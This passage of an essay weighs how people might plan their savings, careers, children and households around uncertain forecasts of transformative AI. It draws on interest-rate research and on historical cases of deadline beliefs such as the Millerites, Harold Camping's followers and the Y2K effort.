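Savings could also become more valuable because they determine who benefits from AI. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), automation shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to be rich by then. They will lend only at a very high interest rate, but they accept lower returns on productive capital because owning it adds to their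 wealth when AI arrives. If control is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. This result depends on the model's assumption about who gets control of AI. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, wealth would no longer determine who benefits.

An ordinary pension might offer little protection even if Maresca is right. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces human labour will give powerful institutions less reason to care about people and make those institutions harder to remove. According to a note added later, many readers took "capital" to mean only money, when it also includes factories and data centres. Someone with £200,000 in a retirement fund owns very little of a data centre and has no say in how it is run.

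The case for saving against job loss is easier to make, since people could lose their jobs well before AI transforms everything else. In a forum discussion, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one contributor thought savings would be more valuable to people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, though being able to change direction quickly would be more valuable still. A computer science student there planned to invest in AI companies, reasoning that the shares should rise if AI made programmers redundant. This hedge makes sense, but it can fail if the student invests in today's leading companies and an unknown one overtakes them. Shares are also unsuitable for money needed soon, such as next month's rent.

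### What people did when they feared nuclear war

Economists have some evidence that people save less when they fear a catastrophe. Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who expect a shorter life have less reason to put off spending. His *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for how much Americans save. Some versions used the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Others used an index of press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, a greater threat went with a much lower rate of private saving, and the relationship was statistically significant.

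Slemrod rightly did not regard these tests as conclusive. The editors had moved the clock only about a dozen times in nearly forty years, so anything else that changed around the same times, such as inflation or tax rates, could have produced the pattern. The clock also reflects the editors' views, which ordinary families may not share.

He then compared countries. According to *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), a country's saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percent of its people who expected a world war. American history suggests that this estimate is too large. Gallup found that the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989. If the pattern across countries also held over time, the American saving rate should have risen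 by about nine percentage points in those six years. It fell a little, although many other things changed as well.

The best of these studies, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993), used telephone surveys of individual Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were more often running down their savings, and planned to save less. This remained true after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, so general pessimism is less likely to explain both the fear of war and the low saving. But a survey of this kind can't prove that the fear caused the low saving.

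Belief in a fixed date can have a much stronger effect. Economists tested followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, and most preferred $5 immediately to hundreds of dollars after his predicted doomsday. But AI might not push saving in the same direction as the threat of nuclear war, because it gives people a reason to save for unemployment, which nuclear war did not.

### What interest rates show

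If enough people stopped saving because they expected transformative AI, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' beliefs about AI should therefore affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They consider two extreme outcomes, in which AI either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. Expecting either outcome should raise real rates, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead.

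Economists express this with a formula called the Ramsey rule. With a term added for the risk of death, it is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and *g* is the growth of consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and it equals 1 in the middle column of the retirement table and 2 in the last. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate becomes 31%.

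A mere chance of transformative AI affects bond returns much less than certainty would. Suppose money will be worthless to investors once AI arrives, because they will be dead or already have all they want. An inflation-linked bond that pays out in 2050 is then useful only if AI hasn't arrived by then. If investors see a 10% chance that it won't have arrived, they will pay only a tenth of the usual price, which adds about 9.6 percentage points to the bond's yearly return. If they see a 60% chance that it won't have arrived, the lower price adds only about 2.1 points.

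In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and concluded that investors do not strongly expect a new industrial revolution soon. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres had probably added to it. On the rough bond calculation, 2.75% is far too low if investors share Kokotajlo's view, but not obviously too low if they agree with the panel, so investors may be less sceptical than they seem.

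Halperin was speaking before METR's report on Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face. He also accepted that it would be hard to tell from interest rates alone whether people expected growth to rise to 5%, although growth that fast would be astounding for a rich country.

In theory, interest rates should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect rapid growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025, on which leading companies released major AI models. Rates fell instead, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasts of general AI moving to earlier dates.

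Perhaps investors took each release as a sign that growth would be slower, or that an extreme outcome was less likely. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations in which investors expect growth to speed up. AI might enrich people who already save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell which explanation is right, so for now low interest rates are weaker evidence against short timelines than the original argument implied.

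How much reason people have to save also depends on the kind of growth they expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects AI to produce cheaper versions of what she already owns has little reason to save, but someone who hopes to buy an arthritis cure in 2040 has a very good reason to.

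Chow and colleagues concluded in their original forum post that either timelines are long or markets are badly wrong. Someone sure that markets are wrong might borrow heavily now, expecting to be rich or dead before the debt matters. An investment fund can make that bet with a small part of its money, but a family that takes out a second mortgage to make it will still owe the bank if AI arrives ten years later than expected.

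### Study and careers

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May, he set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior government official can influence AI policy now, but a new graduate usually can't and may do more good by building skills for later.

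Todd doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead. Consultants earn much more now, and even if their pay falls while plumbers' pay rises, plumbers might not catch up for a long time. He would steer the student towards office work that depends on managing people or handling messy situations. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks AI has strengthened the case for the trade, because robots will take longer to master complicated physical work.

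Todd bases his optimism about jobs on cases where machines took over only part of the work. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that reads scans makes them more productive without replacing them, and hospitals now employ more of them than before. Cash machines halved the staff that each American bank branch needed, but banks then opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years before online banking reduced it. These cases show that jobs can survive partial automation for a long time, but Todd recognises that they are less reassuring about AI that can do everything. In an Epoch AI model he cites, wages rise tenfold even after AGI, then crash once companies have fully adopted it. But if people still do even 1% of the tasks, wages might keep rising indefinitely.

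Todd thinks people who want to work on the dangers of AI can change career in as little as a few months. He suggests reading the essential material, taking a short course, asking organisations what they need, and producing a piece of work to show them. Many of those organisations are short of managers, accountants and communicators, so people without technical training can apply. Ord, by contrast, lists a major career change and a PhD among the projects that take years to bring benefits. Both can be right, since an accountant can start a new job within months and still need years to become an expert on AI policy. Todd was promoting a book and works for an organisation that exists to encourage such moves, so his timetable is worth checking with people who have recently tried it.

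One reader of Ord's essay goes further and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. This reader gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and argues that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for an accountant who joins a safety organisation. It is much less true of a medical student who leaves in her fourth year, because her half-finished training won't let her practise.

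Ord's forecast gives only about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives during a three-year degree, so fear of running out of time is a weak reason to drop out. It is a stronger reason under the forecasts from Lifland's group. Even then, a student with a good job offer can often ask for a year's leave, try the job and see whether she is good at it before giving up her place.

Most people have no such offer. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) describes practical advice as shallow, soon out of date or meant for "a tiny elite", based on its writer's own attempt to plan a career. Surveys don't show much about what people in this position do. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, reported that about half of people worry about losing their job to AI, but a person can worry for years without changing their plans.

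Todd has also given advice on life outside work. The podcast *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) covers saving more, building a network of well-informed people and learning skills that are either close to AI or far from it. An earlier post, *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024), suggests finding a safe place outside the city and becoming a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States or a close ally. It presents these steps as useful even if AGI is not imminent. Savings and friends are useful either way, but a forecast is not a good enough reason to emigrate, because a family that does so can lose its work, its language and the grandparents' help with the children.

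### Having children

Having a child is permanent, but couples who put it off can't get back the years in which they might have had one. Waiting three years to see what happens usually makes little difference at 28, but at 39 it may end the chance of having a child. Waiting until the future is clear is particularly risky if Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until the events themselves.

A child born in 2027 would be 11 in 2038, Ord's median year for transformative AI, and 23 in 2050, when AGI is still less likely than not to exist, on the rough reading of the panel. Parents who accept those forecasts should expect years of ordinary parenting. Those who think AI may well kill everyone within five years have to decide whether a short and happy life is worth giving to somebody, a harder question that a better forecast won't answer. Unemployment is a more practical worry, and a couple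 can prepare for it by saving for longer or moving nearer to relatives before they have a baby.

The Book of Jeremiah contains instructions both to start a family and not to, each based on a forecast. After Babylon had taken many people from Jerusalem into exile, the prophet Hananiah promised that God would break Babylon's power within two years. Jeremiah wrote to the exiles that they would be there for seventy, and told them to build houses, plant gardens, marry and have children. But God had told Jeremiah himself not to marry or have children in Jerusalem, because families there would soon die of disease, war and hunger. A couple weighing AI forecasts today doesn't know whether they are like the exiles, who had a long wait ahead, or like the people in Jerusalem, where disaster would soon strike.

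### Reserves and habits that need no date

Gerrit Gong's church has a well-developed tradition of household preparation. Latter-day Saint leaders advise members to build up a three-month supply of the food they normally eat, store drinking water and save a little money regularly. Where legal and practical, they also recommend a longer-term supply of foods that keep for years, such as rice and beans. Families eat the everyday food and replace it, so they waste very little. The reason for preparing comes from a verse in the church's scriptures, "if ye are prepared ye shall not fear."

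These reserves are useful because a family doesn't have to predict the emergency. The same food can help them through a flood, an illness or the loss of a job to AI, whether in 2027 or 2045, though it can't replace a career or protect them from extinction. Members also fast for about a day each month and give at least the value of the meals they miss to people in need, which helps households that can't build up their own reserves. Hebrew free loan societies offer similar help through interest-free loans to people who need money for rent or training.

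In one of Jesus's parables, a rich farmer with a huge harvest decides to build bigger barns and then eat, drink and be merry for years, but he dies that night, before he can enjoy what he stored. Jesus says the farmer's mistake was to store up treasure for himself and not be rich towards God. The farmer could also have shared his harvest with neighbours who had too little.

Regular rest also helps people prepare. In Exodus, God tells the Israelites to rest on the seventh day even during ploughing and harvest, when farmers have the most reason to keep working. Someone who works every weekend because she expects AGI in 2027 may manage it for a year, but she will be exhausted by 2035 if the forecast is wrong. Muslims and monks who pray at fixed times each day have several occasions to stop following the news. A secular reader can get part of the benefit by checking AI forecasts once a month,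 which is frequent enough for anyone whose pension isn't due for 24 years.

### Sorting the choices

How risky a choice is depends mainly on what would happen to the household if the forecast failed.

| | Sensible on any timeline | A bet the household can reverse | Ruinous if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | An emergency fund; pension contributions that an employer matches | Pausing extra pension contributions for a year | Spending the whole pension; borrowing more than ordinary wages can repay |
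| Study | Learning skills that many employers want | A year's leave to try a job in AI safety | Dropping out near the end of a degree with no offer and no right to return |
| Work | Keeping up contacts in more than one field | A short contract, with savings to cover a gap | Giving up a professional licence that would be hard to regain |
| Children | An honest conversation about what each partner wants | Waiting two years at 28 | Waiting for certainty until it is too late |
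| Home | Stored food; neighbours who know each other | Renting in the country for six months | Selling up and moving somewhere with no work, school or friends |

Some people can recover from a choice that would ruin others. A 22-year-old whose parents would take her back can recover from a failed year in San Francisco, but a single father with two children and no savings may not recover from three months without pay. Couples also have to agree. If one partner expects AGI in 2028 and the other expects to retire in 2050, they can contribute to a pension that their employer matches and still take a trip to Italy, but neither should mortgage the house based on a forecast the other doesn't share.

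## What happened to communities that acted on a deadline

In the autumn of 1844, some American families left crops in the fields and shut their shops because they expected Jesus Christ to return on 22 October. They made no plans in case they were wrong. Researchers have since studied other people who faced a deadline, including followers of a radio preacher and students who were late for a talk. These studies give some idea of what people will sacrifice for a deadline and what they do after it passes.

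### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, based his forecast of the end of the world on Daniel 8:14, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took the cleansing to mean Christ's return and counted each day as a year, starting from 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes I issued a decree about Jerusalem. Since 2,300 − 457 is 1,843, Miller expected the end between March 1843 and March 1844.

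Christ did not return in the year William Miller had predicted. Some of his followers, the Millerites, had noticed that the calendar has no year zero, so his calculation should have given 1844, not 1843. In August 1844, at a camp meeting in New Hampshire, the preacher Samuel Snow argued that Christ would return on the Jewish Day of Atonement, which he placed on 22 October. Miller had avoided naming a day and accepted this one only about two weeks before it came.

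Historians usually put the number of Millerites at about 50,000 or more. Some paid off their debts or gave money away, and a Philadelphia tailor closed his shop in honour of "the King of kings". According to Adventist histories, Leonard Hastings of New Hampshire refused to dig up his potatoes, which were still sound in November, while a blight ruined those his neighbours had already stored. Many of these stories come from newspapers that mocked the Millerites or from churches that descend from them, so it is hard to know how common such sacrifices were. The most famous story, that believers waited in white robes, is probably false. Francis Nichol, an Adventist writer, looked for a reliable witness in the 1940s and found none, and most later historians accept his conclusion.

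Hiram Edson, a farmer who had waited with friends in western New York, recalled that they "wept, and wept, till the day dawn". Joshua Himes, who ran Miller's newspapers, asked believers who still had money to help those who had none left for the winter. Many followers gradually returned to their old churches or gave up religion, while others set new dates. Miller admitted he had been wrong about the date, but he died in 1849 still expecting Christ to return soon.

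### Building hospitals while expecting the end

The next morning, Edson instead concluded that on 22 October Christ had entered the innermost room of a sanctuary in heaven. On this view, Miller had the date right but had mistaken what would happen, and nobody could check the new claim because the event had taken place in heaven.

The group that adopted Edson's idea might easily have stayed tiny. Some members thought God had closed the door of salvation to everyone who rejected Miller's message, which left them nobody to recruit. They dropped that belief in the early 1850s. Many also distrusted formal churches, but their printing press needed a legal owner. In 1863 they organised the Seventh-day Adventist Church, with about 3,500 members.

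Parents in the young church did not know whether to pay for an education that Christ's return might interrupt. James White, one of the church's founders, answered one of them in its paper in 1862, writing that Christ's coming very soon was "no reason why the mind should not be improved".

The church opened a health institute in Battle Creek, Michigan, in 1866 and a college there in 1874. Ellen White, James's wife, whom Adventists regard as a prophet, taught that caring for the body was a religious duty. She also opposed setting any new date. The church hoped to warn the whole world before the end and needed printers, teachers, nurses and missionaries to do it, so belief in a near end became a reason to train people. Adventists now have more than 22 million members, thousands of schools and over 200 hospitals, and they still expect Christ to return soon.

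The Adventists could start projects with long lead times because they kept expecting Christ's return but stopped naming the day. Ord asks something similar of the AI safety community. But the Adventists changed course only after their prediction had visibly failed, and they took 22 years to open their first hospital. They were also an unusual minority. Even if every member in 1863 had once followed Miller, which was not the case, they would have made up only about 7% of 50,000 Millerites. Judging the effects of a failed deadline by Adventist hospitals therefore takes into account only the group that survived.

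### The flying-saucer group

Psychologists' usual example of a failed prediction involves a much smaller group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

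*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that members had avoided publicity before the date and sought it afterwards. When no saucer came, Martin received a "Christmas message" saying that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light, and members contacted the newspapers. The psychologists explained this with a theory they called cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable when a belief clashes with the facts. If they have given up a great deal for the belief and have friends who share it, they may ease the discomfort by winning converts instead of changing their minds. The psychologists thought the theory explained the Millerites too.

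Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes Festinger's account, based partly on a box of Festinger's papers that had only recently become available. He writes that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her chief supporter, sent the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed both of his letters. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots, yet the psychologists described this as a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for about an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented his visit as evidence of a recruiting drive.

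The researchers also helped cause the events they described. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was God's favourite son. After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked her first explanation and left the house, then came back and said his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the Christmas message only after that. Another observer invented a dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from space. Researchers and paid observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, so the study could not show how believers behave without outside influence.

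Even the number of believers is in doubt. According to the 1956 book, 33 people attended the meetings in Michigan, where Laughead lived, and only eight of them were heavily committed. A year later, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

The group dissolved, and the aftermath looks more like collapse than a surge of faith. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy or of the Christmas message in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers published. Laughead had lost his university job for promoting the prophecy, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter after relatives questioned his sanity.

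Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. He also doubts that the flaws in this study undermine the theory of cognitive dissonance. That seems right, since psychologists have tested the theory in many experiments unrelated to Martin.

Scholars of new religions also disagree about how often groups survive. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that members typically reinterpret the predicted event as an invisible, spiritual one, as Edson did, and carry on. Kelly re-examined the five groups that Melton lists as survivors. He says that two broke up at once, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth. But some of Kelly's own evidence fits Melton's argument. When the flood failed to come, Laughead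 offered a spiritual interpretation, that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted".

Other researchers have looked for the burst of recruiting and not found it. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described Pentecostals who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The group came out with their faith intact but made no special effort to win converts. Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the end several times, and the failed dates reduced their recruiting. A missed date seems more likely to shrink a group than to make its members recruit more, although their wider beliefs often survive. If the AI predictions for 2027 fail, AI safety organisations probably have more reason to worry about losing donors and volunteers than about fanaticism.

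### Five dollars now or five hundred later

People may misremember how strongly they believed in a date once it has passed. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by testing believers beforehand. Harold Camping, who ran the Family Radio network in California, had told listeners that the end would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economists offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and larger sums, up to $500, payable after it. They made the same offers to a group of Seventh-day Adventists.

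Most of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have waited for hundreds of dollars. The Adventists, who also expect the end but set no date, would usually wait for a somewhat larger sum. The Adventists' willingness to wait makes it less likely that Camping's followers took the $5 simply because they doubted the economists would pay.

The choice indicates roughly how certain a person is. If money will be useless once the world ends, and we ignore the few weeks' delay, someone who prefers $5 now to $500 later must think there is less than a 1% chance that the later payment will be of any use (5 ÷ 500). The highest estimate from Lifland's group is a 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks money will be useless afterwards should still give up $5 today for anything over about $14 payable in January 2028 (5 ÷ 0.35). A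 forecast with substantial doubt therefore justifies much smaller sacrifices than a date someone is sure of.

The sample was only a few dozen people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually devout. Taking the $5 was also a cheap way for followers to show an interviewer that they believed. But some had made far more expensive choices. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements for the date.

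After 21 May, Camping said that God had carried out an invisible spiritual judgement and that the physical end would come in October. In 2012 he apologised and called his prediction sinful. Family Radio later sold stations in several large cities. It could recover by shrinking, but a retired man who has spent his savings has few ways to replace them.

### End-times belief and climate policy

Few believers spend their savings because they expect the world to end on a certain date, but many more might care less about the distant future. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future*, looked for this effect in a national American survey. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* dates the survey to 2007, but a passage from the paper quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013) dates the sample to 2006.

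In the survey, 56% of respondents said they believed that Jesus would return to Earth someday. Respondents also rated, on a four-point scale, how far they agreed that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent devastation and loss of life for future generations. Believers were more than 12% less likely to agree strongly, after the two political scientists allowed for party, ideology, views of the Bible, distrust of the media and other differences. Without the adjustments for party, ideology and media distrust, the gap was nearly 20%, according to Nature World News (2013). Some of the gap therefore reflects politics rather than theology, and politics may explain more of it than the survey could measure.

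Barker and Bearce think that believers see less point in paying for benefits a century away because they expect life on Earth to end before then. But their survey question doesn't identify people who expect the end soon. As Carter (2013), in *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, objects, the creed that most churches use has included Christ's return since 381, so the question captures almost every traditional Christian. Other surveys between 2006 and 2020, several of them collected in Religion in Public's *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020), show how much the wording matters:

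| What American adults said they believed | Share |
|---|---|
| Jesus will return to Earth someday | 56% |
| Jesus will return by 2050 | About 40% |
| We are very likely entering the prophesied end times | 35% |
| The world will end in my lifetime, as Revelation predicts | 13% |

The first and last rows suggest that fewer than a quarter of the people who expect Christ to return also expect to be alive when the world ends, though the comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples. A 12% average gap could come from a strong effect on that small group, a weak effect on everybody, or something the survey didn't measure.

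In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians suggests an answer. Many people in her nine focus groups rejected government action because they distrusted government, whatever they thought about the climate. Others disliked warnings of catastrophe because they thought the Bible, not scientists, foretells how the world will end. The survey's statement combined these issues, so a person could disagree with it for reasons unrelated to the Second Coming.

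She did find apathy at a Pentecostal church whose pastor was preaching that the last days had come. One member felt sorry for polar bears but thought their fate was part of the world ending "like it's supposed to". The same member thought climate research wasted money. Most people she met elsewhere had bank accounts, sent their children to college and saw no excuse for neglecting the Earth. One said the Bible "didn't tell us to be stupid".

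Focus groups can't show how common each attitude is, and the researcher saw little environmental work beyond recycling. Still, the interviews suggest that people neglect the long term when they think the end is close and fixed, and that believing it will come someday has much less effect. If the same is true of AI, a person who expects AGI sometime this century may plan much as her neighbours do, while a group that talks every week about 2027 is at greater risk of neglecting its pension fund, archive and younger members.

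### Seminary students in a hurry

A deadline might also make people less attentive to the people in front of them. John Darley and Daniel Batson tested this at Princeton Theological Seminary in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). Forty students each prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to record it. Half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials have passed him by. The other half were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

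The psychologists varied how rushed the students felt by changing what an assistant told them before they set off.

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered some help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| They should go straight over | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| They were already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Darley and Batson counted telling somebody else about the man as help. Of the students due to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson treated that difference as unreliable because chance could easily have produced it. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that they tended to support an effect of the parable. The experiment had only 40 students, too few to show that the parable had no effect.

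The effect of hurry is also uncertain. In a direct comparison of the most and least hurried groups, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard if one more of the ten late students had stopped. Batson and several colleagues ran a related experiment in 1978 and found that hurry mainly reduced helping among students who thought the experimenter badly needed them. Those students had already promised to help the experimenter when they met someone else who needed help, so the ones who didn't stop weren't necessarily callous.

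People who work on a cause that feels urgent know that conflict. A campaigner who ignores a distressed colleague because a bill is due on Friday may sincerely believe she helps more people by working. But the students were late by minutes, while even the shortest AI forecasts leave months. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a charity whose staff expect AGI in 2028 and go home at five. It is more relevant to a charity that treats every new model as an emergency, because its staff may feel late all the time.

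### Whether AI urgency is religion in secular form

Some scholars think these religious cases are more than an analogy for AI. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writers on AI had adopted the structure of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, described a flawed present that would soon give way to a perfected world, where people would leave their weak bodies and live on in machines. Geraci also thought such promises brought the field prestige and money.

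Religion journalists now make similar comparisons. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a Religion News Service podcast about "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some people hope that AI will overcome death and others fear that it will end civilisation. Askonas similarly describes godlike AI as a copy of Christ's return.

The resemblance between AI predictions and stories about a final judgement could be a reason to doubt the predictions. People brought up in a culture full of such stories may accept a similar prediction on weaker evidence than they would demand for a duller one. If they would have expected a sudden end whatever the evidence showed, their expectation tells us little about AI.

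But showing where an idea came from does not show that it is false. Although the talk of apocalypse that followed the atomic bomb also drew on the Bible, the bomb was real. Geraci's comparison explains why certain stories about AI attract people, but finding out whether AI will match experts by 2028 requires examining AI itself.

Defenders add that the forecasts rest on measured trends. This is a good reply, but numbers alone are not enough, since Miller also calculated his date. He worked from an ancient text that no new observation could change, and his movement chose another date only after the old one had passed. Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, published a check on *AI 2027* well before the leap it predicts, and measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo has also moved his forecasts both later and earlier. People who check and revise their forecasts this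 way can discover that they are wrong before the deadline.

However, the measurements cover only part of the argument. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic can't be extrapolated to the end of ordinary careers or the takeover of a government, so forecasters have to use their own judgment for those steps. Until more people can see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, critics who compare the forecasters to a priesthood will have some basis for the comparison.

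Miller and Camping were wrong because the event they predicted did not come, whereas in the 18 months that Todd examined, superforecasters and AI experts were mostly wrong because AI improved faster than they had predicted. Over a longer period, though, AI experts have also predicted progress too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

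Geraci's comparison is more useful as a warning about what people may do when a date passes. Suppose that in 2028 a forecaster says AGI arrived on time, but inside a laboratory where the public can't see it. He would be reasoning like Edson, who said the predicted event had taken place in heaven. Unlike Edson, he might be right, and independent evaluators could inspect the laboratory to find out. A forecaster can guard against this temptation by writing down now what outsiders could observe if he were correct.

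A further difference is that people who believe a forecast about AI can change the outcome, either by helping to cause what it predicts or by acting on the warning to prevent it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička uses the sociologists' example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička argues that the expectation of transformative AI could disrupt society in a similar way before the technology arrives. For instance, if enough students abandoned medicine because they expected AI to replace doctors, hospitals would be short of doctors whether or not AI was ready.

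### The Year 2000 problem

Many early programmers saved computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Nobody knew how many payroll, power station and hospital systems contained errors like this, or whether one failure would cause others.

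Governments and companies acted on warnings about the Y2K bug. Estimates of what they spent worldwide range from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Programmers searched old code, corrected it and tested systems by setting their clocks forward. The power stayed on when 1 January 2000 came, but some systems failed. For example, a fault in a British hospital's screening program gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

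The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may never have been great and much of the money may have been wasted. The quiet night doesn't show which is true, because it would have been quiet in either case.

Supporters of the Y2K repair effort can point to faults that appeared early. A Michigan grocer sued his till supplier in 1997 because the tills kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers also found and repaired many faults during testing, so the problem was real.

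Sceptics compare places that prepared a lot with places that did not. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared comparatively little yet had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this argument in 2005 and added that many small businesses and schools also avoided serious problems without much preparation. He concluded that organisations could have left many minor systems alone and fixed them when they failed.

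This is the best evidence against the larger budgets, but countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and they benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. Fixing systems only after they fail is also sensible for a school's timetable but reckless for air traffic control. The work on critical systems was probably worth doing and much of the rest was not, though nobody can say how much was spent on each.

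People outside the computer industry also prepared for Y2K. Gary North, an American Christian writer, predicted that computer failures would bring down modern society, and some believers stored food or moved to the country. Stored food could still be eaten in 2000, but selling a house and leaving a job was much harder to reverse.

The programmers had an easier task in one respect than people trying to make AI safe, because they knew the exact date, understood the fault and could rehearse the deadline on a spare computer. AI has no agreed date, and researchers don't know how to test for every way a more capable system might fail. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, people will have the same argument about whether the danger was real, with less evidence to settle it. Companies could leave better evidence by publishing faults as they find them in testing, including what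 each one might have done outside the test. Records made at the time would be more persuasive than the recollections of people who have to justify what they spent.
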